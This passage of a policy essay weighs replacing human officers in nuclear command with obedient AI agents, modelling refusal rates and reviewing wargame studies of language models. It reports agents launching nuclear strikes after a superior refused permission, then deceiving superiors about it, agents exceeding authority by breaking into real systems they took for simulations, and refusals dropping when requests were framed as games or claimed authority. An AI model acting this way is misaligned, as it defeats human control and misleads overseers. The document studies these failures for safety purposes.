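The harms are no easier to estimate. A rogue crew might fire a few weapons while a president might order hundreds, which would make D_b much larger than D_u. But Feaver (2017) warns in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that even one detonation could set off an escalatory spiral, so D_b and D_u may be closer than the size of the first strike suggests. D_g is harder to interpret, because retaliation does not bring anyone back once enemy missiles have destroyed a country's cities. Most of the harm from a likely refusal would come earlier, by encouraging an enemy to attack, and the formula has no term for that.

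### A worked example

Suppose the harms are equal and people almost never block a justified order. Let U be one in 10,000 and b one in 1,000. Obedience then lowers the total risk if s_b is below U/b, which is 10 percent.

If people would stop 5 percent of reckless orders, the yearly chance of a disaster is 1.05 in 1,000 with people and 1 in 1,000 with obedient agents. If they would stop 30 percent, the chance with people falls to 0.8 in 1,000, and the agents are clearly worse. Even if people would stop none, replacing them with obedient agents removes only about an eleventh of the risk, because most of the risk comes from the leader.

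The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If a reckless order would do ten times as much harm as an unauthorized launch, the break-even point falls to 1 percent. If unauthorized use is as likely as a reckless order, as it might be in a country that hands out usable weapons early in a crisis, obedience lowers the total risk regardless of what the officers would have done.

Blocked justified orders also matter if people can't tell them from reckless ones. A missile crew that sees only a coded message may refuse both kinds equally often. Call that common rate s. The condition becomes

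U·D_u > s·(b·D_b − g·D_g)

If justified orders are half as likely as reckless ones and the harms are equal, the break-even rate rises from 10 to 20 percent. If the two kinds of order are equally likely, refusing at random has no net benefit, and obedience always helps.

A single value of b also leaves out differences between leaders. Suppose nine presidents in ten have a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of giving a reckless order, the tenth has a chance of one in 100, and people would stop a fifth of such orders. With U still at one in 10,000, obedience makes the country safer under each of the nine careful presidents but less safe on average across all ten, where disobedience prevents about 22 disasters per 100,000 years and causes 10. A government installing the agents would not know which kind of president would come next.

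The economist Sah (1991) makes a related argument about political authority in general in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*. When fallible people share authority, one person's bad judgment has less effect. Concentrating authority need not worsen the average result, but it makes results more volatile, and volatility is dangerous where a society can fall below a level from which it struggles to recover, as it clearly could in a nuclear war.

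### When leaders expect obedience

So far we have treated b as the same whoever carries out the orders. But a leader who knows that every order will be obeyed may give different orders.

Feaver's agency theory, set out in *Armed servants* (2003), borrows from economics to treat civilian leaders as a principal and the military as an agent that acts for them but has its own preferences. Officers "work" when they diligently do what civilians want and "shirk" when they don't, even if they are busy with something else. *Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's ideas to Africa, compares a general who exaggerates the cost of an operation he would rather avoid to a mechanic who recommends expensive repairs. Whether officers shirk depends partly on whether they expect civilians to notice and punish them, and Feaver stresses that punishment is not automatic.

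Economists usually suggest monitoring agents more closely or aligning their preferences with the principal's. A perfectly obedient AI agent would be an extreme case of the second remedy.

Feaver mostly asks how officers respond to what they expect from leaders, but leaders also respond to what they expect from officers. A president who thinks the generals will balk, leak or resign has a reason to build a case for a strike before ordering it, or to drop the idea. This restraint acts before there is an order to refuse, so it would leave almost no trace, and obedient agents would remove it.

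Let b′ be the yearly chance of a reckless order once leaders expect obedience. Obedience now helps only if

U·D_u + g·s_g·D_g > b·s_b·D_b + (b′ − b)·D_b

In the worked example, suppose b′ is 1.5 in 1,000. The left side is 0.1 in 1,000, and the right side is at least 0.5 in 1,000, even if people would never have stopped anything. Obedience therefore raises the risk at any value of s_b. The same is true for any increase in reckless orders of more than a tenth.

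Leaders might also become more careful. Sah compares organizations where a project needs several approvals with ones where a single manager can approve it. A manager who knows that nobody will check the decision should usually set a stricter standard. By the same reasoning, a president who can't count on a general to catch a mistake should think harder. But Sah's result describes how a manager should act to get the best expected outcome, and a president in a rage may not act that way.

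If people would have stopped 30 percent of reckless orders, leaders would have to give a fifth fewer of them for obedience to leave the total risk unchanged. A drop that large seems most plausible for mistaken retaliation, since a leader who is sure the forces will obey later has less reason to rush. For threats and strikes that a leader actually wants, expecting obedience probably increases the number of reckless orders.

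### The right to be wrong

Some people would reject the comparison because it treats an officer's refusal as good whenever the outcome is good. Feaver's theory rests instead on the principle, quoted in *Agency Theory*, that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong." Officers may argue strenuously against a foolish adventure, but if the civilians persist, Feaver thinks "foolish working" serves the republic better than "enlightened shirking". Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, likewise leave it to elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public to check contentious policies.

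An obedient agent does almost what this principle asks. Yet Feaver also told the Senate that taking people out of the launch sequence would be foolhardy. The two views can be reconciled because voters can choose someone else at the next election after most foolish policies, but may not be able to after a nuclear war. The right to be wrong also doesn't extend to plainly illegal orders, which officers must refuse.

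The remaining cases are terrible orders that are lawful or appear to be. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, points out that American military doctrine has a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable one for some lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. So even without AI, officers have little guidance on how much disobedience is proper. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, concedes that the right to be wrong has strained military professionalism over the past thirty years.

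The formula can include the principle as a cost. Let C be the damage to civilian control each time the chain blocks an order, whether or not the order was wise. Obedience then helps when

U·D_u + g·s_g·D_g + (b·s_b + g·s_g)·C > b·s_b·D_b

If C is half of D_b, the break-even s_b in the original example doubles to 20 percent. C would have to be as large as D_b for civilian control to fully outweigh the benefit of stopping reckless orders. Someone could hold that view about a small strike at sea, but it is hard to hold about a war that kills millions, including many of the voters whose authority civilian control protects.

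### Where in the chain a refusal counts

The value of s_b depends on how the chain combines individual decisions. Suppose each of a squadron's five missile crews independently refuses a reckless order 10 percent of the time. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, so the order fails only if at least four crews refuse, which happens about 0.05 percent of the time. If the order instead has to pass through five people in sequence, any of whom can stop it, the same 10 percent chance of refusal stops it about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

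Sah and the economist Joseph Stiglitz studied this difference in companies. Their paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compared hierarchies, in which a project must win approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one manager can approve it. As Sah explains, a polyarchy accepts more projects, both good and bad. It does better when managers reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones, because giving a project a second chance at approval then helps more than requiring a second approval. The people who turn a president's decision into a launch message resemble a hierarchy. The missile crews are closer to a polyarchy, except that a launch takes two crews.

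*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also examines how much consensus a committee should require. Sah's version gives the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting, assuming that members err independently. Applied to launch crews, it shows how strongly the two-vote rule favors launching. Suppose each crew refuses 10 percent of reckless orders and 5 percent of justified ones. If the crews' votes were meant to judge the order, requiring two of five would be right only if the expected benefit of carrying out justified orders were about 7 to 15 times the expected harm of carrying out reckless ones. If the expected benefit and harm were equal, all five crews should have to agree.

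The rule has to work even after an enemy has destroyed some of the capsules, and the Air Force did not design it to test whether crews think the president's decision is wise. But the calculation shows why doubts among the crews contribute so little to s_b.

Replacing the crews may be the easiest case for obedience because they prevent so few reckless launches. If b is one in 1,000, five independent crews prevent one about every two million years. Obedient agents would lower the total risk if they removed a larger risk of unauthorized use than that, provided leaders did not order launches more freely and the agents added no new dangers. Five people in series, however, would prevent about four reckless launches in 10,000 years, which is four times the entire risk of unauthorized use in the worked example.

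In practice, people near the top can block an order less firmly than this, because a president can go around them or dismiss them. Suppose the president has time to find one replacement for each person who refuses, and the replacement also refuses 10 percent of the time. Each post then stops the order only 1 percent of the time, and the chance that any of the five stops it falls from 41 percent to about 5 percent. Much of the protection comes from the time it takes to find someone more willing.

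### When refusals come together

These figures depend on people's refusals being statistically independent. Refusals by identical AI copies would not be, because the copies would all refuse or all comply. If each of five copies refuses an order 10 percent of the time, the five together also stop it 10 percent of the time, no matter how many refusals are needed to stop it.

| Arrangement | Five independent people | Five identical AI copies |
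|---|---|---|
| Any two of five can launch | 0.05% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 41% | 10% |

These copies are not perfectly obedient, and real models may not be either. Replacing people with such copies would make refusal about 200 times as effective among missile crews, but it would remove three-quarters of the protection among the officials who handle an order one after another.

The same would happen to justified orders. If a shared fault makes the copies reject one genuine order in ten, the squadron fails to launch one time in ten, however many copies there are. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, urges the United States to put more weight on redundancy and on avoiding common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once.

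People also tend to refuse the same orders, though less uniformly. Suppose one reckless order in ten is so flagrant that each person has an 80 percent chance of refusing it, while the rest look ordinary and each person has only about a 2 percent chance of refusing them. The average refusal rate is still about 10 percent, but the five crews would now stop about 7 percent of reckless orders instead of 0.05 percent, and five people in series would stop about 20 percent instead of 41 percent. The estimate for crews is probably too high, because they would rarely see what made an order flagrant.

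### How often people would stop a reckless order

The case for a high s_b rests mostly on unexpected orders. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2017 hearing, Feaver said an angry president who woke up the military would need many people's cooperation, and they would ask why he wanted a strike. Officers would also want to know what legal authority they were acting under. Kehler said he could imagine saying "Wait. Stop." even when time was short.

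The same witnesses gave reasons to expect a low figure when missiles seem to be on the way. Feaver thought everyone on the panel believed the system would carry out the president's order in that case. Kehler said that after warning of an attack under way, commanders would turn to the prepared strike options. He also did not think an order was illegal merely because the president had skipped the usual consultation.

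It was also unclear what test an officer who doubted an order should apply. Senator Todd Young asked for the legal standard that decides whether a strike is proportionate, and neither Kehler nor Brian McKeon, the former Pentagon official, could name one. Young also knew of no training in applying the legal principles to particular nuclear crises. Kehler replied by pointing to the more general training in the law of armed conflict that everyone in the military receives.

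Davis, who once worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, thinks that most of the effort on the command system has gone into carrying out the president's decision rather than making sure it is sound. He also recalls a Cold War worry that in an extreme crisis, military leaders would tell the president that striking first was the nation's only chance of survival. Subordinates who gave such advice would increase b, no matter how willing they were to refuse orders.

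A single s_b therefore averages over different situations. Suppose people would stop half of all reckless orders that come out of the blue but only 1 percent of those given during an apparent attack or a war. If a fifth of reckless orders come out of the blue, the average is about 11 percent, just above the break-even point in the worked example. If only a twentieth do, the average is about 3 percent, and obedience looks better. If Wellerstein is right that the out-of-the-blue case is not the main worry, the lower figure is probably closer, though officers might also stop some bad orders in a slower, conventional war, which would raise the average.

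### Whether anyone can know these numbers

All these probabilities are guesses, and history constrains some of them, but only weakly. No American president is known to have given a reckless nuclear order in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the chance were 3.6 percent a year, a run that long would still happen about one time in 20. The record is also compatible with a chance of one in a million. The lack of any known unauthorized use constrains that probability just as weakly.

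Near misses help a little, because they let analysts split b into parts. Davis describes the night of November 9, 1979, when the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting a large Soviet attack. A second call confirmed it, and a third said it was a false alarm. Officials blamed a training tape, but according to Davis the cause was a software fault that apparently nobody could reproduce. Analysts can count how often alarms get that far, but they still have to guess what a president would have done if the third call had come too late.

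History provides almost no evidence about s_b, because subordinates have had no such orders to refuse. Even the best-known attempt to interfere is hard to classify. Davis notes that Schlesinger later told an interviewer he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command from "hotheaded free-lancers" in the White House, which would mean his 1974 instruction was not a plan to resist Nixon.

A defense ministry can count drug offenses, failed drills and officers who break the rules, but not the orders that leaders never gave because they expected trouble. If planners include only what they can measure, obedient agents will look better than they are.

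But even without an estimate, a government that replaces people with obedient agents is acting as if the inequality holds, and one that keeps people is acting as if it doesn't. If the harms are equal and few justified orders would be blocked, the comparison depends only on the ratio of U to b, not on the absolute chance of a nuclear disaster. Someone who thinks reckless orders are at least 100 times as likely as unauthorized launches should want to keep people in the chain if those people would stop more than 1 percent of reckless orders.

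An analyst who is unsure of s_b needs only its average value if the other quantities are fixed, because expected harm falls in a straight line as s_b rises. Suppose the analyst thinks officers are equally likely to stop none of the reckless orders or 40 percent of them. The average is 20 percent, twice the break-even point in the worked example, so the analyst should keep the officers even though there is an even chance that they would stop no reckless orders.

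## How AI models behave when given nuclear options and orders

No real AI model obeys perfectly. Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, in simulated nuclear crises, and the results have made alarming headlines. But most of these experiments gave the model the president's role, whereas an obedient agent would carry out orders in the war room or at the missile base.

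### Judgment, authority and refusal

A leader needs good judgment about whether to use nuclear weapons. A launch officer needs to stay within their authority, which means not launching without an order and stopping when a superior says so. If the officer is also meant to check the leader, they have to recognize when a valid order is reckless and refuse it.

A model could do well at one of these and badly at the others. A model that starts wars when it plays the president might still be a faithful launch officer, because someone else would decide whether to launch. And a model that never chooses to launch would look very safe in a wargame but might refuse a justified order, which would fail the Always requirement.

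By definition, a perfectly obedient agent stays within its authority and never refuses a valid order. Its judgment about starting a war would matter little while a president was alive to decide. It would matter more if the agent advised the president, or had to work out whether the conditions in a dead president's order had been met.

### An agent whose superior always said no

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the launch officer's position. It ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models available by early 2025. In 4,800 of these, an agent had up to 30 rounds to accomplish a task by choosing from a short menu of actions. Two of the four scenarios involved war, with the agent trying either to make its country dominant or to resist a foreign invasion. In those, the menu included drone surveys, messages, tactical analysis and several weapons,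 and a nuclear strike was the only catastrophic action. The other two scenarios took place in a biology laboratory.

A second model described what happened after each action. It was set to report a bad outcome about three-quarters of the time, which kept the agent under pressure. The agent had authority to take the catastrophic action, but its instructions encouraged it to ask a superior first if unsure, and the superior always refused permission.

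Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates between 13 and 99 percent depending on the model and the scenario. In the war scenarios, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently declined. Most models launched more often to resist an invasion than to gain dominance. About 72 percent of the catastrophic decisions came within the first ten rounds, so most were not the result of a long crisis.

Many of these launches show poor judgment rather than disobedience, because the agent had the authority to launch and never asked anyone. In others, the agent asked for permission, was refused and went ahead anyway. For some models, this happened in as many as 80 percent of the runs that ended in catastrophe.

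Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that it must get permission before using the catastrophic action. In one version the superior refused, and in another the superior gave a noncommittal answer. They ran each scenario 1,000 times. The permission requirement worked well but not perfectly. GPT-4o never launched in pursuit of dominance. When resisting an invasion, it launched ten times in the noncommittal version and eight times in the version where the superior refused. In five of those eight cases it launched without asking, and in the other three it asked and then ignored the refusal.

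A rate of around 1 percent is far too high for a nuclear weapon, and even the scenario with no launches is only limited evidence of safety. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without launching, its true launch rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, the limit the Department of Defense sets for a premature detonation in a credible accident, would take about 3 million runs without a launch. Those runs would also have to resemble the crises the agent would face.

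In the remaining 9,600 simulations, an agent had launched without asking and its superior demanded an explanation. The agent could admit the launch, deny it, answer vaguely or blame someone else. On average, agents deceived their superior in about 40 percent of cases after a war for dominance and 20 percent after resisting an invasion. An inquiry that relied on such an agent's account could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

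Among the conventional models, those with better scores on a reasoning test took the catastrophic action less often. But the four models trained to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1, had unusually high rates despite their strong scores. Better reasoners were also more likely to go ahead after a refusal. Results from only 12 models, all now old, are weak evidence of a general trend, but they are enough to show that developers can't assume better reasoning brings better obedience.

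The experiment's design probably raised the launch rates, because an agent that could see its task failing had a limited set of actions and no way to stop. When Xu and colleagues let GPT-4o abandon the task, it launched much less often, though still frequently. GPT-4o also launched more often when the description made the strike sound effective, and less often when it made the harm sound worse. The agent therefore responded to consequences, and a different description of the same strike could have changed its choice.

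### Models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) found that all five language models it tested in wargames escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the study behind the recent headlines, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modeled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ran from complete surrender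 to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 95 percent of them. Tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes mostly on military targets, also occurred in 95 percent of games. In 76 percent, a side escalated to threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games.

The paper reports two figures of 95 percent, one for nuclear threats and one for nuclear use, which explains why accounts of it disagree. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for threats. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says nuclear use was "near-universal". The figure for use may be slightly too high, because it includes every choice at or above limited nuclear use, and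 two of the choices above that level are threats.

The models differed a good deal. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

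GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although it looks like the most dangerous model in the last column. Payne's rules included accidents, which gave a nuclear-level choice a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, to represent garbled messages, technical failures and unauthorized acts. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both choices into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to blaming the models for escalation that the rules added at random.

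Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. They represent failures in the execution chain, so agents that carried out orders exactly would have changed events in most games. Such agents would also have prevented both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, at least on those turns. But they would still have carried out the tactical strikes that GPT-5.2 did order and the attack that Gemini ordered.

GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when it faced a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in only 17 percent of its open-ended games, but in every game that ended at a fixed turn. In one fixed-turn game, it was losing a contest over mineral deposits and reasoned that it had no turns left in which to recover. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have badly underestimated how readily it would escalate to nuclear use under a deadline.

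None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even a symbolic one. Their mildest choice was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. A model like this would be a poor adviser to a president trying to end a war.

The models also showed some good judgment. In a scenario where intelligence reports warned of an imminent enemy strike, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might start the war Claude was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their original positions. Like Petrov, it doubted information that seemed to demand a quick response. In the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn.

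### What the games rewarded

Under Payne's scoring, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won immediately. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty of their own. Threats against cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model trying to win therefore had reasons to cross the nuclear threshold that a real leader would not have.

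The scenarios added more pressure. In one, the models were told that the side to strike first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of the regime and that all options had to be considered, despite the reasons for the taboo on nuclear weapons. These scenarios are fair tests of how a model would act as a leader who believes a strike is coming, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often models would use nuclear weapons in an ordinary crisis.

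League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result by starting without giving the AI players a goal. The players ran two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and could describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. At first they avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When one country was given additional tactical nuclear weapons, the players again backed away from war, without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

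League and Dawson suggest that the objective, rather than the model's character, produces the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame the text that models learn from, which has much more about threats and deterrence than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they can't separate the two explanations. Payne's results suggest that both matter. GPT-5.2 behaved differently when the deadline changed, which supports the objective as a cause, and different models also behaved differently in the same scenario.

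If the objective matters most, the problem is partly obedience. A country told to win the dispute on its own terms followed its instructions, but by means their writer may not have wanted. To obey as its leader intends, an agent would have to know which means the leader had ruled out without saying so. The risk of it using unwanted means is lower when the order is to carry out a prepared plan than when it is an instruction such as "stop their advance".

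*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which AI players usually kept nuclear strikes limited. Those games most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, whereas 86 percent of the games in Payne's tournament ended in a knockout. Wargame results depend so much on the rules that no single percentage can show how a model would behave in command.

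### Asking for advice many times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, without a game. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in short scenarios written by international relations experts. Half of the 151 scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the others dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each model five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

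Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its escalation answers, and threats in 8 to 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9 percent, though it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's wargame, where it used nuclear weapons far more often, in 64 percent of games. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games that long. The deadlines, the scoring and an opponent that kept escalating might explain the other 36 points or so.

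The models' advice was not very consistent. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most about 8 percentage points.

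This inconsistency affects whether copies of one model could check each other. Copies sometimes disagree because models choose their words partly at random. On the escalation questions, agreement between runs ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has measured the correlation between two copies' attempts at an unauthorized launch, but suppose it were about 0.5. If each copy had a one in a thousand chance of attempting one in a given period, the chance that both would do so would be about one in 2,000. Requiring two copies to agree would then halve the risk, while requiring two independent guardians to agree would cut it a thousandfold. Engineers might also turn off the randomness to make the agents more predictable, which would make the copies more alike.

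Few tests cover models from late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested several of them in November. Each model had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its own side's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Despite the title, the scenario did not specify a nuclear weapon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, in 13 when they were French and in none when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

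Sonnet's restraint here depended on who would die rather than on how many or why, which is a problem for anyone hoping that a model's own reluctance would restrain a reckless leader. An agent with that pattern would be a weak check on a strike against China, and China could not rely on it to retaliate against the United States. However, the samples are small, and the pattern did not appear in the larger Claude Opus 5.5.

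### When the simulation is not a simulation

A model may respond to a wargame as a game rather than as a real decision. People bomb cities in board games without being dangerous, and a model trained on thousands of war stories might continue one in the style that the scenario suggests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) offers some support for this. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

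Framing a scenario as an exercise can therefore remove a refusal, and rates from wargames may overstate what models would do if they believed the stakes were real. But a nuclear launch agent would spend nearly all its time in drills, and a realistic drill has to look like a real order. If the agent launches freely whenever it thinks it is in a drill, its safety depends on never mistaking a real crisis for an exercise.

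AI agents made that kind of mistake in 2026, though not with weapons. In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that it was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases, whereas many of the simulated agents in the study by Xu and colleagues did try to conceal their actions.

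In these incidents the agents exceeded their authority while pursuing a task. Screeners trying to identify people who might start a war look for anger, instability or disloyalty, but an agent could fail this way without any of these, while trying hard to do its job.

Someone who claims authority may also be able to persuade an agent to break its rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), researchers gave agents rules to follow in an office-like setting, and compliance fell sharply when a manager claimed to authorize an exemption. Deferring to a manager is sometimes reasonable, since managers can waive many rules, but in nuclear command it would be disastrous if a general such as Thomas Power could waive the requirement for a presidential order.

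### Orders that are valid but reckless

No model in these experiments received a valid order to launch. The superior in the study by Xu and colleagues always said no, Payne's models had no superior, and the models that Jensen and colleagues tested gave advice. The results therefore cover the models' judgment in some depth, but offer only limited evidence on whether they stay within their authority and almost no information about how they would respond if a president ordered something terrible.

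*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School gave eight models 322 requests that would violate the laws of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. The models could recognize and reject openly unlawful requests across many areas of the law, but the paper describes this ability as fragile. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measured how often models chose civilian targets in a simulated conflict and how many civilian casualties they tolerated. It found that the models differed enough that choosing one also means accepting a particular level of legal and moral risk.

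Neither experiment is much like a launch order. A request for help attacking civilians is obviously wrong, while a coded launch message specifies a plan and a time without showing whether the attack is justified. The model also has no special reason to obey the person making the request, whereas the president has legal authority to order a launch.

Authority might make refusal less likely. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents, like people, complied with unsafe requests more often when the requesting agent had higher status. The requests came from a standard collection that includes some as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the result may not carry over to war crimes. If it does, a model would refuse a president less often than it refuses the ordinary users in most safety tests.

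A direct test would put the model in the launch officer's place and vary whether the order is valid and the reasons for giving it. Each kind of order would test a different aspect of the model's behavior.

| Order the model receives | If it launches | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and justified | It meets the Always requirement | It blocks a justified order |
| Valid but reckless | It carries out reckless authorized use | It acts as a check |
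| Invalid | It commits unauthorized use | It meets the Never requirement |

The refusal rates in the top two rows would be the model's *s_g* and *s_b*, the chances that it blocks a justified order and a reckless one. Testers would need to measure both, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on reckless orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to launch in the war scenarios, which might reflect good judgment or a general aversion to nuclear weapons. Testers could tell which only by giving it a justified order.

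The test should also vary how much information the model has. In the war room, a president might say in front of the model that he wants to destroy a city to punish an insult, and the model could refuse for that reason. A model at the missile base, like today's crews, would lack the information to distinguish that order from a justified one.

Measuring *s_b* would take far fewer runs than proving that unauthorized launches are rare. If a model refuses about 10 percent of reckless orders, 400 independent trials would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. It would be much harder to write 400 orders that are reckless in realistic ways and that the model believes are real.

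## Building refusal into an AI agent

Testers can measure how often a model happens to refuse a reckless order, but designers could also decide in advance which orders an AI agent should refuse. If that worked, a government could replace its officers with AI agents and keep the check that the officers' doubts provide. The agent would be less than perfectly obedient by design, and it would need a rule for deciding which orders to refuse.

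### A test for orders

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, a law article from 2021, proposed such a rule. They want a military AI agent to examine every order that reaches it, whether the agent would carry out the order itself or is watching over a person who would. They compare it to the anti-stall mechanism in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. The test has four stages:

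1. The agent checks that the order is authentic.
2. It applies the law-of-war tests of distinction and proportionality, which also bind human officers, and checks that the attacker has taken all practicable precautions to spare civilians, such as choosing a less destructive weapon.
3. It compares the order with the rest of the applicable law and with the country's rules of engagement, which tell its forces when and how they may fight. It also looks for signs that the commander is acting out of revenge or fear.
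4. It carries out the order or refuses it.

The second and third stages keep running, so new information can still stop an attack. If the order fails at any stage, the agent chooses among three kinds of refusal. In a passive refusal, it tells the commander what seems wrong and lets the commander give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but will still consider similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

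Grimal and Pollard think their test might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner shot down in 1988 by the American warship Vincennes, whose crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. An agent running the test might have picked up the airliner's identification signal and stopped the missile. But the crew didn't want to shoot down an airliner, so an obedient agent that told them about the signal would probably have done just as well. An agent's ability to refuse makes a difference only when a commander hears its objection and still insists on the order.

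Grimal and Pollard acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison with aircraft also shows how automated safety systems can fail. In 2019 a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 MAX fleet.

### A launch order, then silence

In Grimal and Pollard's most extreme scenario, two nuclear-armed states are at war. The president of one orders a nuclear strike, and the order passes through central command to a submarine captain and to a general who oversees several launch sites. Then all communications fail. They compare this to the film *Crimson Tide*, in which two submarine officers argue over whether an unreadable later message has canceled their launch order.

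An agent on the submarine would first check the codes, which are correct, and then the target. It would refuse if it found no sign of a military target, or if it found evidence that the strike was aimed at the civilian population. If the target was a military base, the order would pass the distinction check.

The proportionality check is less demanding than it sounds. Grimal and Pollard suggest that it might depend on whether strategic-level leaders had authorized the launch and all the civilian harm they expected from it. But a president who orders an atrocity has authorized it, so an agent that accepts this authorization as enough will find every valid order proportionate.

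The precautions check depends on what the agent learned before the radio went silent. If it had already established that the country had tried every other suitable way to defeat the enemy, it would let the launch go ahead. If it calculated that another weapon could achieve a similar result, it should stop the launch, at least until it had more information, which might never come with communications down. This standard is close to Colangelo's argument about when a nuclear order is manifestly illegal.

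Grimal and Pollard recommend only passive refusal for nuclear weapons. They doubt that states would accept a machine that blocked nuclear orders outright, and they want people to keep control of strategic decisions. The agent would offer "a word of caution" without overriding the commander's experience and rank, which is nearly what an obedient AI agent would do.

In their own scenario, the agent can't warn the president, so the submarine captain has to act on the warning. This could help because a captain with a well-founded legal objection may find it easier to refuse. But if an agent has also replaced the captain, the warning reaches nobody with authority to decide.

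Grimal and Pollard also say an agent is most useful high in the chain of command, because once an order has gone out to several sites, one crew may refuse while another launches. They ask whether the president's nuclear football could contain an AI system that could stop a mistaken order before it reached the war room.

### Refusing without fear

Their best argument for a machine is that it could refuse an order without fear for its job, its life or its family. A human officer who refuses risks a court-martial, a criminal record, the loss of a career and the contempt of comrades. A machine could also check an order against a thick volume of rules before a captain could find the right page.

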